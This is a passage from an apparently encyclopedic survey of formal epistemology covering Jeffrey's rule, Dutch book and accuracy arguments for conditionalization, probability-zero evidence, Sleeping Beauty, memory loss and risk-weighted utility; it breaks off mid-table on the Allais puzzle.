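Applying Jeffrey's rule twice can give different results depending on the order. Suppose the doctor's credence in a positive result first rises to 0.8 after the glimpse, and their credence in illness then rises to 0.7 after seeing the patient. The doctor ends up with credence 0.70 in illness and 0.85 in a positive result. In the reverse order, the final credences are 0.77 in illness and 0.80 in a positive result.

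Some philosophers consider this a fatal flaw, since the order in which you have two experiences shouldn't matter. Leitgeb and Pettigrew endorse the reply, spelled out by Marc Lange, that the experiences are not the same in the two cases. Seeing the patient first raises the credence in a positive result to 0.625, and raising it from there to 0.8 takes a weaker glimpse than raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. If we describe each experience by how much it multiplies the odds, the order makes no difference.

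Jonathan Weisberg raises a more difficult problem about background beliefs. Suppose a test strip turns red if the result is positive, and the doctor has credence 0.1 that the lamp in the room is red, whatever the result. The strip looks red, so the doctor's credence in a positive result rises to 0.8. If the doctor then learns that the lamp is red, this credence should fall back to 0.5, because the strip would have looked red anyway. But rigidity keeps the credence in a red lamp at 0.1 conditional on either result, so the lamp and the result remain independent. Learning that the lamp is red therefore leaves the doctor's credence in a positive result at 0.8.

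Defenders of Jeffrey's rule can apply it to a finer partition. After the glimpse, the doctor might have these credences:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| White lamp | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Red lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The total credence in a positive result is still 0.8, but it now falls to 0.5 if the doctor learns that the lamp is red. However, the doctor has to use background beliefs to work out these four numbers before applying the rule. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, therefore proposes a different policy, under which background beliefs affect how you respond to an experience and later learning can undercut the support the experience gave. Konek also defends this policy on grounds of accuracy.

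### Do the arguments for conditionalization extend to Jeffrey's rule?

Brad Armendt adapted the betting argument to Jeffrey's rule in 1980. Suppose the glimpse will raise the doctor's credence in a positive result but lower their credence in illness conditional on a positive result, from 0.6 to 0.5. Before the glimpse, a bookie sells the doctor a bet on illness for 0.6, with a refund if the result is negative. Afterwards, the bookie buys the bet back for 0.5. With the side bet from Lewis's argument, the doctor loses 0.05 whatever happens.

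In 1987, Brian Skyrms added a third stage, at which an oracle announces the true result. Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, notes that this set-up must allow bets on your own credences at the middle stage. A bookie can then guarantee a loss for people whose departures from the rule depend on what they glimpse. But neither argument shows that conditional credences must always stay fixed. The doctor's glimpse of the strip is evidence about the lamp as well as the result, so the doctor can reasonably change their credence in a red lamp conditional on each result.

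The accuracy argument is less favorable to Jeffrey's rule. When a positive result must have a credence of 0.8, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the credences in the positive cells by the same factor. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule, which minimizes expected Brier inaccuracy, gives a different answer because it raises the positive cells by equal amounts and lowers the negative cells by equal amounts, stopping at zero.

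| | Ill, positive | Not ill, positive | Ill, negative | Not ill, negative | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.808 |
| Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.795 |

Under their rule, the doctor's credence in illness is only 0.45. The doctor also becomes certain that the patient isn't both ill and negative, although a blurry glimpse can't rule that out. Leitgeb and Pettigrew regard the two rules as solutions to different problems, since adding rigidity as a constraint would lead to Jeffrey's rule. They see it as an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a credence from zero.

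The choice of score matters here, whereas in the standard learning set-up every strictly proper score favors conditionalizing. The logarithmic score gives Jeffrey's rule without assuming rigidity, because the expected penalty becomes infinite if you give zero credence to a cell with positive prior probability.

### Learning that something is true and learning how

Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that rigidity can fail even when you become certain of something. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. Conditionalizing on this gives a credence of 1/3 that both did. That is right if someone simply tells you that the coins didn't both land tails. But suppose you see the left coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin still has an even chance of heads, so your credence that both landed heads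 should be 1/2.

Yablo's rule, "active conditioning", averages over what the observation might have shown you:

new P(H) = Σ new P(you were shown f) × old P(H | you were shown f)

Here you were shown either Al's coin or Betty's landing heads. The two possibilities are equally likely, and your credence that both coins landed heads is 1/2 in either case, so the average is 1/2.

A defender of conditionalization will reply that you learned that the coin on the left landed heads, not just that at least one did, and conditionalizing on that also gives 1/2. Yablo accepts that we can nearly always find a proposition that gives the right answer, but thinks this is often a story made up after the fact. For less clear observations, the proposition would be too complicated for anyone to know in advance what follows from it. This is a fair complaint about using conditionalization as practical guidance,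 but it doesn't show that the rule gives the wrong answer about the coins, where the extra evidence is easy to state.

Yablo also thinks that logically equivalent statements can support different conclusions. Suppose you have credence 0.5 that your ankle is sprained and, independently, 0.5 that it is broken. A doctor says it is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so conditionalizing on it leaves your credence in a break at 0.5. Yablo thinks the credence should rise, for example to 0.75 if the doctor's evidence was equally likely to show just a sprain or both injuries. Here too, it seems simpler to conditionalize on the fact that the doctor chose those words.

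Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) shows exactly when this kind of reply is available. Extending a result by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, it proves that you can represent a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors as conditionalizing in a richer model if and only if the prior and posteriors satisfy a general form of Reflection. For example, suppose the doctor's glimpse is equally likely to leave their credence in a positive result at 0.8 or 0.2. Their credence in illness is then 0.52 or 0.28, and these average to the prior of 0.4. We can therefore treat each possible glimpse as an extra proposition on which the doctor conditionalizes.

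### Becoming certain of something false

The doctor might also become certain of a positive result when the test was negative. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, credits Rescorla with noticing that the main arguments for conditionalization all assume that whatever you become certain of is true.

In Lewis's bets, the doctor who plans to move to 0.5 after a positive result buys the tickets before the test. If the doctor then misreads a negative result as positive, he or she sells the bookie a ticket on illness for 0.5. The earlier tickets refund their price because the test was negative, so the doctor makes a profit of 0.45 if the patient is healthy.

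Rescorla repairs the argument by changing the last bet. Whatever the doctor believes about the result, the bookie still offers to buy a bet on illness for 0.5, but now cancels it if the result was really negative. A doctor who is certain of a positive result considers the price fair. A doctor who is certain of a negative one expects the bet to be cancelled, so doesn't object. The doctor now loses 0.05 in every case, even after misreading the result. People who conditionalize remain safe, because any set of bets that made them lose whether or not they were mistaken would also make them lose when they weren't, and Skyrms's theorem rules that out.

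This theorem is about how to respond to a new certainty, not whether to have it. A doctor who is certain of a positive result would pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the result is positive, a bet that can lose money but can't gain any. Rescorla doesn't find this worrying, since it isn't a sure loss. But suppose the doctor knows they misread one result in ten, in either direction. After reading "positive", they should have credence 0.9 that the result was positive, and Jeffrey's rule then gives a credence of 0.56 in illness. Updating this way has an expected Brier score of 0.2144, compared with 0.2160 for treating every reading as certain.

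### A prior that mixes the possible posteriors

Pettigrew reaches Rescorla's conclusion from a more general principle, that your prior should be a weighted average of your possible posteriors, with the same weights for every proposition. It isn't enough for each credence to lie between its possible future values. Suppose you have credence 0.3 in X and 0.6 in Y, and will become certain either that both are true or that both are false. Each credence lies between 0 and 1, but your credence in X requires a weight of 0.3 on becoming certain that both are true, and your credence in Y requires a weight of 0.6.

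If your prior isn't a mixture of your possible posteriors, a bookie can guarantee you a loss. Pettigrew also proves that other credences dominate yours. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.4 in illness and will later have either 0.6 or 0.8. Replacing the prior with 0.5, and the posteriors with 0.5 and 0.7, reduces the total Brier score whichever posterior the doctor ends up with:

| Total Brier score, prior plus posterior | Ill | Not ill |
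|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Replacement: 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, then 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Replacement: 0.5, then 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The theorem covers the same scores as Pettigrew and Briggs's. Its converse also holds, so no alternative dominates a prior that is such a mixture.

To derive conditionalization, suppose the doctor will become certain either that the result is positive or that it is negative. The prior credence in a positive result is 0.5, so each posterior must have a weight of 0.5. The prior credence in "ill and positive" is 0.3, and only the posterior for a positive result gives it any credence. The credence in illness in that posterior must therefore be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. This derivation doesn't require the doctor to be right about the result.

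The principle is a form of Reflection, so Pettigrew considers whether the usual counterexamples to Reflection threaten it. He isn't worried about someone who expects a drug to make them think they can fly, because the principle implies only that their present and future credences are jointly irrational, and the future ones plainly are irrational. He has no firm view on whether the principle is right about someone who responds to the same evidence in different but equally reasonable ways at different times. Suppose your opinions tend to be more extreme in the evening, when you are stressed, and more moderate after a night's sleep. If you know exactly which credences you will have in the morning, the principle implies that your evening and morning credences are jointly irrational, even though each set is reasonable on its own.

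### When the evidence had probability zero

Suppose the doctor will measure the level of an enzyme, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The doctor considers all levels equally likely and thinks the chance of illness at level x is x. If the level is exactly 0.3, the natural response is a credence of 0.3 in illness. But the prior probability of that exact level is zero, and so is the probability of "ill and exactly 0.3", so the ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A version of conditionalization that relies on the formula therefore allows any response, as in Nielsen's example of the disease with three strains.

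One response is that no instrument is perfectly precise, so the doctor learns only that the level lies in some short interval, which has positive probability. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, agrees that exact measurement is an idealization but thinks it still needs a theory, because models in statistics, economics and robotics constantly rely on it.

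The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov provided one in 1933. Instead of defining a conditional probability for each exact level separately, he put a condition on the whole plan. For every range of levels G that has a probability, the plan must satisfy

P(H and the level is in G) = ∫ over G of (planned credence in H at level x) dP(x)

Kolmogorov's condition requires the planned credences, averaged over any range of levels, to equal the prior credence that the patient is ill with a level in that range. For levels below 0.5, that prior credence is 0.125. A plan to adopt credence x at level x gives 0.125, but a plan to adopt credence 0.5 at every level gives 0.25. When there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence, each with positive probability, the condition gives the same answers as the ratio formula.

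Rescorla calls following such a plan "Kolmogorov conditionalization" and proves that anyone who plans otherwise is open to a sure loss. Suppose the doctor plans to adopt a credence of x − 0.1 whenever the level is above 0.5. Before the measurement, a bookie arranges to sell the doctor a ticket on illness for x if the level turns out to be above 0.5. If it does, the bookie then buys the ticket back for x − 0.1. The doctor also buys a side bet that costs 0.05 and pays 0.1 if the level is above 0.5, and so loses 0.05 overall whatever the level is. Rescorla also proves the converse, that people who follow Kolmogorov's condition are safe from a sure loss. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2023) extends both results to people who may become certain of a false measurement.

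These results leave some gaps. Changing the plan at a single level doesn't affect any of the averages, so the doctor could plan to become certain of illness at exactly 0.3 and still satisfy the condition. In some unusual cases, no plan satisfies it. In others, a plan can satisfy it while ignoring the evidence. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, and for every countable set of numbers, you learn whether the set contains the chosen number. This tells you which number it is, since a set with one member is countable. Yet keeping your prior unchanged satisfies Kolmogorov's condition, so you could learn the number and still have zero credence that it was picked.

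Rescorla replies that this example requires you to grasp uncountably many propositions at once, and that such cases don't arise in scientific applications. Meehan and Zhang argue that plans that ignore the evidence in this way do lead to a sure loss. Rescorla objects that their definition counts losses that the bookie might be unable to detect and so might never collect.

### The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox

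Suppose a meteorite is equally likely to land anywhere on a perfectly round Earth, and you learn that it landed on a particular great circle, a circle that divides the surface into two equal halves. Landing exactly on that circle had a prior probability of zero. If you treat the circle as the equator of a coordinate system, every part of it seems equally likely. But if you choose coordinates in which the same circle passes through both poles, the meteorite is more likely to have landed near the equator than near the poles.

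To see why, we can replace the circle with a thin region around it. A band around an equator has the same width all the way round, whereas a slice between neighboring lines of longitude is widest at the equator and narrows to a point at the poles. The probability that the meteorite landed within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2 if we use slices, but only 1/3 if we use an even band around the same circle.

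Kolmogorov concluded that there is no single probability conditional on the circle alone. The probability depends on what you might have learned instead, such as a different latitude or a different longitude. Many philosophers find this unacceptable, but Rescorla defends it. It also makes practical sense, because an instrument that measures latitude has a differently shaped margin of error from one that measures longitude. In the Monty Hall problem, too, the right response depends on what the host could have shown you instead.

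Yablo discusses a related puzzle by Alexander Pruss. Infinitely many people, including you, each roll a fair die, and an angel reports that all but finitely many of you rolled six. Your own roll can't affect whether this is true, so the report is equivalent to saying that all but finitely many of the others rolled six. The others' rolls are independent of yours, so it seems your credence that you rolled six should stay at 1/6. But if everyone reasons this way and bets against having rolled six, all but finitely many will lose. Yablo thinks your credence should rise to at least 1/2 if the report is about "all of you", because your die may be one of the sixes the angel saw, but not if it is only about the others. The reported event had a prior probability of zero, so the ratio formula can't settle what your credence should be.

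### Conglomerability and countable additivity

A prior is conglomerable over a partition if it never lies outside the range of your credences conditional on the partition's members. For example, if your credence in rain would be at least 0.7 whatever you learned, it should be at least 0.7 now. With finitely many members, conglomerability follows from the probability axioms, because the prior is a weighted average of the conditional credences. With infinitely many, it can fail unless credences are also countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for an infinite list of propositions of which at most one can be true, your credence that one of them is true equals the sum of your credences in each.

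A fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers violates countable additivity. Each number must have credence zero, since giving them all the same positive credence would make the total infinite, yet you are certain that some number will win. De Finetti and others thought such credences could be rational.

There is a simple Dutch book against them. If you have credence zero in each number, you should be willing to give away a ticket on it. A bookie who collects a ticket on every number is certain to win 1 from you. However, this requires infinitely many bets. Rescorla thinks such books reveal no defect, because a package of that many bets can be bad even if each bet is acceptable by itself.

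Failures of conglomerability can lead to a sure loss with only two bets. Suppose there are two independent lotteries of this kind, and you have credence 0.5 that the second winning number will be larger than the first. You then learn the first number. Whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so you become certain that the second is larger. A bookie can buy a ticket from you for 0.5 beforehand that pays 1 if the second number is larger, and sell it back to you for 1 afterwards.

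You conditionalized throughout, using the conditional credences that the independence of the lotteries seems to require. The guarantee that conditionalizers are safe therefore doesn't extend to this case, and Rescorla's theorems assume countable additivity. The expected-accuracy argument has the same problem. By your prior, planning to become certain has a worse expected Brier score (0.5) than keeping a credence of 0.5 (0.25). In 2013, Kenny Easwaran extended the argument to infinite settings and concluded that it supports conglomerability as well as conditionalization.

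Dominance arguments are less helpful on this point. Kelley proves that if your credences in a countably infinite set of propositions violate the ordinary, finite probability axioms, some credences that obey the axioms do at least as well in every case and better in some. If your inaccuracy is always finite, they do better in every case. As an earlier section explained, the converse can fail, so credences that obey the axioms may still be dominated. The converse holds under Walsh's weighted score, but then even credences that treat a lottery over the whole numbers as fair, which violate countable additivity, are undominated, so dominance gives no reason to require countable additivity under that score. Pettigrew's theorem about false evidence covers only finitely many propositions.

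## Forgetting and not knowing where or when you are

Suppose the doctor learns that a test was positive, raises their credence in illness from 0.4 to 0.6, and a year later can't remember the result. With no other record of it, the doctor should apparently go back to 0.4. But conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it requires the doctor to stay certain of a result they have forgotten. If the rule only describes ideal performance, as Meacham suggests, it gives forgetful people no guidance. A case devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius suggests that even someone whose memory works perfectly may have to give up a certainty.

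### Shangri-La

Two roads lead to Shangri-La, one over the mountains and one by the sea, and a fair coin decides which one a traveller takes. If she goes over the mountains, she keeps her memories of the journey. If she goes by the sea, false memories of a mountain journey replace her real ones as she enters the gate. She knows all this from the start, so she knows she will remember the mountains whichever road she takes.

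Suppose she goes over the mountains and is certain of this while on the road. Once she is through the gate, her memories are genuine, but she would have had the same ones if she had come by sea. Arntzenius concludes that her credence that she came over the mountains should fall to 1/2. She loses her certainty even though she has forgotten nothing and learned nothing unexpected. She also violates Reflection, since she can foresee the change while still in the mountains.

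A bookie who remembers which road the traveller took can exploit this by selling her a ticket on that road for 1 during the journey and buying it back for 0.5 inside the gate. Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, argues that forgetful people are safe from bookies who know no more than they do. If the bookie had gone through the same gate, he wouldn't know which ticket to buy back. And if the traveller found a ticket on the mountains that she had bought at full price, she could infer that she had been certain of the mountains, and would defer to her earlier, better-informed self.

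Not everyone accepts the drop to 1/2. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the case to argue that your evidence doesn't depend only on your present state. He thinks facts about the past can be evidence you have retained, so you don't always have to infer them from how things now seem. On a view like this, a traveller who came over the mountains could remain certain of it.

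The accuracy argument gives different answers depending on when the traveller makes her plan. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that passing through the gate makes her beliefs about the journey independent of what she believed before. Any plan must then give her the same credence, x, that she came through the mountains, whichever road she took. Before the coin toss, x has an expected Brier score of 0.5 (1 − x)² + 0.5x², so the best plan is a credence of 1/2. Once she is in the mountains, the expected score is (1 − x)², so the best plan is to remain certain. She can know before the toss that she will regret her first plan.

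### Beliefs that change their truth value

Conditionalization has a similar problem with beliefs about the time. In Meacham's example, someone watching an accurate clock is certain at 9:00 that it is 9:00. A minute later, they should be certain that it is 9:01. But conditionalizing can't lower their credence that it is 9:00, and the ratio formula is undefined for learning "it is 9:01" because that had a credence of zero.

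A self-locating belief, such as "It is 9:01", is about your own position in the world and not just about what the world is like. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, retells John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford, who finds a biography of himself. Even if he read in it exactly which aisle Lingens was in that day, he wouldn't know where he was, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens. Philosophers represent such beliefs by assigning credences to centered worlds, each of which combines a possible state of the world with a position in it.

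Meacham and Schwarz both proposed a replacement for conditionalization that accounts for the passage of time. In Schwarz's version, you first move the position in each centered world forward in time and then conditionalize on what you learn. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that under idealized conditions this rule has the usual virtues of conditionalization. It uniquely maximizes expected accuracy, and you are safe from Dutch books over time if and only if you follow it. He doubts that it has convinced anyone, because most philosophers he has discussed it with reject any rule that directly links past and present beliefs. The rule is also harder to apply if you might have slept for an unknown time.

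### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known puzzle about self-locating belief, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads, they let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be?

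Adam Elga, who introduced the puzzle to philosophers in 2000, answered 1/3, and David Lewis answered 1/2. They divided Beauty's credence as follows:

| | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Elga first argues that Beauty should have equal credence in "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday", because the two awakenings feel exactly the same if the coin landed tails. He then argues that if she learned it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. "Heads and Monday" must therefore have the same credence as "tails and Monday", which makes all three credences equal.

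Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes, as it was on Sunday, because she always knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing relevant. Conditionalization seems to require this too. But Lewis also thought that Beauty should conditionalize if she then learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads would rise to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3, even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet.

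That result is hard to accept. In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) give a Dutch book argument for 1/3 that, as Briggs presents it, targets this jump to 2/3. For instance, a bookie could buy a ticket on heads from Beauty for 1/2 on Sunday and sell it back to her for 2/3 after telling her that it is Monday, making a guaranteed profit of 1/6.

People who favor 1/2 can avoid this by following what Briggs calls the Halfer Rule. Beauty conditionalizes only on what she learns about the world, and then divides her credence in each possible world among the positions she might occupy in it. She learns nothing new about the world when she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Under the Thirder Rule, she instead multiplies her credence in each world by the number of positions she might occupy in it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When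 she wakes, there is one such position if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails, so her credence in heads is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, defends 1/3 with a Dutch book. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty an even-odds bet of 15 dollars on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her an even-odds bet of 10 dollars on heads. If her credence in heads is always 1/2, every bet looks fair, but she loses 5 dollars whatever happens:

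| Beauty's gain or loss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday bet on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday bet on heads | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

As in Lewis's original betting argument, the bookie must not profit from knowing more than Beauty does. Hitchcock therefore has the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty and lose the same memories. The bookie never knows which day it is, so he has to offer the same bet at every awakening.

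This requirement rules out a Dutch book that Joseph Halpern proposed against 1/3. Beauty would win 15 on heads and lose 15 on tails from a bet on Sunday, then lose 20 on heads and win 10 on tails from a bet on Monday, so she would lose 5 either way. But if the bookie offers the second bet only on Mondays, and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 and she declines. If he offers it at every awakening, she wins it twice after tails and comes out 5 ahead. Briggs thinks what matters is whether Beauty knows which bets she will face, rather than what the bookie knows, since a bookie could mislead her by accident.

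Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree that Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but deny that this should be her credence. They compare her to someone who seems to be offered two even-odds bets on heads. If a fair coin landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is a hallucination. The person's experiences are the same either way, so their credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But they should refuse the bets, because they would lose two if the coin landed tails and win only one if it landed heads. At 10 dollars a bet, accepting each offer has an expected value of −2.50 dollars. Bradley and Leitgeb think Beauty should refuse the bets on waking for the same reason, since the Tuesday bet exists only if she is going to lose it.

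Draper and Pust find this criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, although they have other doubts about his argument. The comparison is imperfect because the offer in the hallucination case might be fake, which directly reduces its value, while Beauty's offers are always real. If her credence in heads is 1/2, the bet in front of her is equally likely to win or lose 10 dollars, so it is fair when considered alone. To explain why she should refuse it, she has to consider the bet she might make on the other day.

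### Causal and evidential Beauties

Whether she should take the other bet into account depends on her decision theory, as Briggs shows by developing a point from Arntzenius. Beauty's situation is the same at each awakening, so she can be sure that she will make the same choice every time. An evidential decision theorist therefore treats accepting now as evidence of accepting on the other day too, and counts a loss of 20 dollars if the coin landed tails. A causal decision theorist counts only the gain or loss of 10 dollars that this choice causes. So if Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads, she will accept Hitchcock's bets as a causal decision theorist but refuse them as an evidential one.

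Briggs also constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists with credence 1/3. On Sunday, Beauty bets 15 dollars on heads at even odds. Each time she wakes, she accepts a bet that loses 20 dollars if the coin landed heads and wins 5 if it landed tails. She again loses 5 dollars either way. The table gives the expected value of accepting the waking bet in each book, ignoring the small bonus a bookie could add to make it attractive. A Beauty who values the bet at 0 considers it fair, so she can be exploited.

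| Beauty's credence in heads and decision theory | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, causal | 0 | −7.50 |
| 1/2, evidential | −5 | −5 |
| 1/3, causal | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 1/3, evidential | −10 | 0 |

Briggs proves that causal decision theorists who follow the Thirder Rule and evidential decision theorists who follow the Halfer Rule are safe from every Dutch book of this kind. Both will bet on heads only at odds of 2 to 1 or better. The need to avoid a sure loss therefore determines how Beauty should bet, but it determines what she should believe only if we already know which decision theory she should follow.

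### Counting inaccuracy once or twice

The accuracy argument depends on a similar choice. If the coin lands tails, Beauty has the same credence on two days, and someone has to decide whether its inaccuracy counts once or twice. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton worked out what follows from each option. If x is her credence in heads when she wakes, and we add up the Brier scores from all her awakenings, the expected total is

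0.5 (1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x²

This is lowest when x is 1/3, where it is 0.333, compared with 0.375 for a credence of 1/2. If we instead average the scores within each outcome, the expected average is

0.5 (1 − x)² + 0.5x²

This is lowest when x is 1/2, where it is 0.25, compared with about 0.278 for a credence of 1/3.

Both calculations use the same strictly proper score and the same Sunday credences. Briggs thinks causal decision theorists should minimize the total, because being accurate on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to be accurate on Tuesday, so each awakening should count separately. For evidential decision theorists, her accuracy on one day is decisive evidence of her accuracy on the other, so adding the two scores would give too much weight to tails. This matches the betting results, but someone could be a causal decision theorist about actions and still think that repeating a mistake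 doesn't make it worse. The link between decision theory and accuracy is therefore weaker than the link between decision theory and betting.

### Adding an irrelevant detail

Briggs has another argument for the Thirder Rule that doesn't depend on decision theory. It uses an example by Michael Titelbaum, in which a friend rolls a die before Beauty wakes. If the result is odd, the friend shows her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, the friend reverses the order. Beauty sees the Tuesday paper only if she wakes on Tuesday.

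If Beauty sees red, she can rule out the combination of heads and an even roll, since she would then have seen only blue. The three remaining combinations of coin and die had equal credence on Sunday, so the Halfer Rule now gives heads a credence of 1/3. It gives the same credence if she sees blue. Yet the color seems irrelevant to the coin, because it tells her nothing about the day and she is equally likely to see red on Monday after heads or tails. The same problem arises without a friend to arrange the colors. If Beauty tossed a coin ten times whenever she woke up, two awakenings would almost certainly produce different sequences, and the Halfer Rule would again give heads a credence very close to 1/3. The Thirder Rule gives 1/3 with or without these details.

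This is a serious problem for the Halfer Rule, since hardly any two days are exactly alike, but it doesn't rule out 1/2 altogether. "Beauty sees red at some point" and "Beauty sees blue at some point" are both true if the coin lands tails, so they don't form a partition. Like the naive player in the Monty Hall problem, Beauty would change her credence in the same direction whichever she learned. The standard arguments for conditionalizing don't apply to such evidence, so someone who favors 1/2 could deny that Beauty should conditionalize on it. They would then need to replace the Halfer Rule with another rule for what Beauty should do.

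### Starting again from an initial prior

One way to handle lost and self-locating evidence is to condition a fixed initial prior on your present total evidence, a rule Hedden combines with his time-slice view. Nothing you have forgotten affects the result. A doctor who has lost all trace of the positive test returns to a credence of 0.4, and the traveller in Shangri-La has a credence of 1/2 that she took the mountain road, if her evidence is only that she seems to remember mountains. If the prior covers centered worlds, the rule can also handle the clock, because it doesn't start from the credences you had a minute ago.

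In Sleeping Beauty, the answer this repair gives depends on the initial prior. But it excludes the combination that the Halfer Rule recommends, a credence of 1/2 in heads both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Conditioning one prior on both bodies of evidence gives that result only if "tails and Tuesday" has zero credence. So anyone who accepts this repair, treats the two tails awakenings as equally likely, and thinks that Beauty should have credence 1/2 once she knows it is Monday must agree with Elga.

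### Keeping beliefs after the evidence has gone

Schwarz, who used the example of the copied patient against this kind of rule, also defends the conservative principle that you shouldn't revise a belief in response to information you rationally considered irrelevant to it beforehand. In particular, if you knew exactly what you were going to learn, learning it shouldn't change your beliefs.

Ordinary forgetting is a poor test of this idea. Suppose a biologist tells you that frogs have three livers, and years later you still believe it but can't remember why. Keeping the belief seems reasonable, but that may be because the belief is itself evidence, since you probably wouldn't have it unless you had once had a good source. Schwarz therefore prefers stranger examples that rule out this explanation.

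Schwarz argues against explaining his copying cases by counting genuine memories as evidence but not a copy's false ones. In his counterexample, a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue chest. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, you are put that night into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday, you seem to remember two empty chests. Suppose only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, and your credence in blue should be close to 1. Otherwise only one is genuine, and your credence should be 1/2. It therefore rises from 1/3 wherever the treasure is. A bookie can sell you a ticket on "not blue" for 2/3 beforehand and buy it back on Wednesday for 1/2 or less. Schwarz himself advises keeping a credence of 1/3 in each chest whatever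 you see, because you know that your Wednesday beliefs can't depend on what you saw.

In another of Schwarz's cases, nobody loses any evidence. You and Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. After heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies. After tails, it splits you instead. Either way, 100 people wake up in 100 identical rooms, and you can tell that you aren't Pedro or one of his copies. If you were equally likely to be any of the 100 people, you would be 99 times as likely to find this after tails as after heads, which cancels the coin's bias. Updating on this evidence would therefore lower your credence in heads from 0.99 to 0.5, although you knew beforehand what waking up would be like. Schwarz thinks your credence should stay at 0.99.

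Schwarz argues that dropping to 0.5 reduces expected accuracy, but this depends on how we count, as it did with Beauty. If each outcome of the toss counts once, the expected Brier score of credence x is 0.99(1 − x)² + 0.01x², and the best credence is 0.99. If we add up the scores of all 99 copies after tails, the second term becomes 0.99x², and the best credence is 0.5. He acknowledges a similar uncertainty about how to count your winnings and losses after tails. His conservative principle may still be right, but in this case the accuracy and betting arguments don't independently support it.

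The case for updating earlier beliefs is clearer when there is only one of you. Suppose you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. You should believe that one apple is left, and Schwarz thinks this is because you should keep the information that there were two and update it. His opponents can say that you should believe it only if you still remember the first two. Schwarz replies that forgetting is irrational only in the way that having to work out a mathematical problem is, since an ideal reasoner would never need to do either. People with limited memories may be right to discard information they are unlikely to need.

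The same distinction explains his two answers about Shangri-La. Engineers designing a robot for the journey who couldn't protect its memory at the gate should make it unsure which road it took, which is also the result of using the initial prior. An ideal traveller who came over the mountains would still know that she did.

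## Aversion to risk and credences without exact values

The expected-value arguments assume that you rank plans by expected value and have a single prior with which to calculate it. Some philosophers think a rational person can instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, or have credences that no single set of numbers represents.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of rational caution. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how it works. You start with the value of an option's worst outcome and then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes have values u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, the option's risk-weighted expected utility is

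u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a function such as r(x) = x², which gives less weight to improvements that aren't certain. Even if every dollar matters equally to this person, a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing is worth only 0.5² × $10, or $2.50, to them, so they would prefer a sure $5.

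The main evidence that such caution can be rational comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. You will get one ticket out of a hundred, and in each of two lotteries you choose between a safe option and a risky one. In the last column, r(x) = x² and each dollar counts as one unit of value.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
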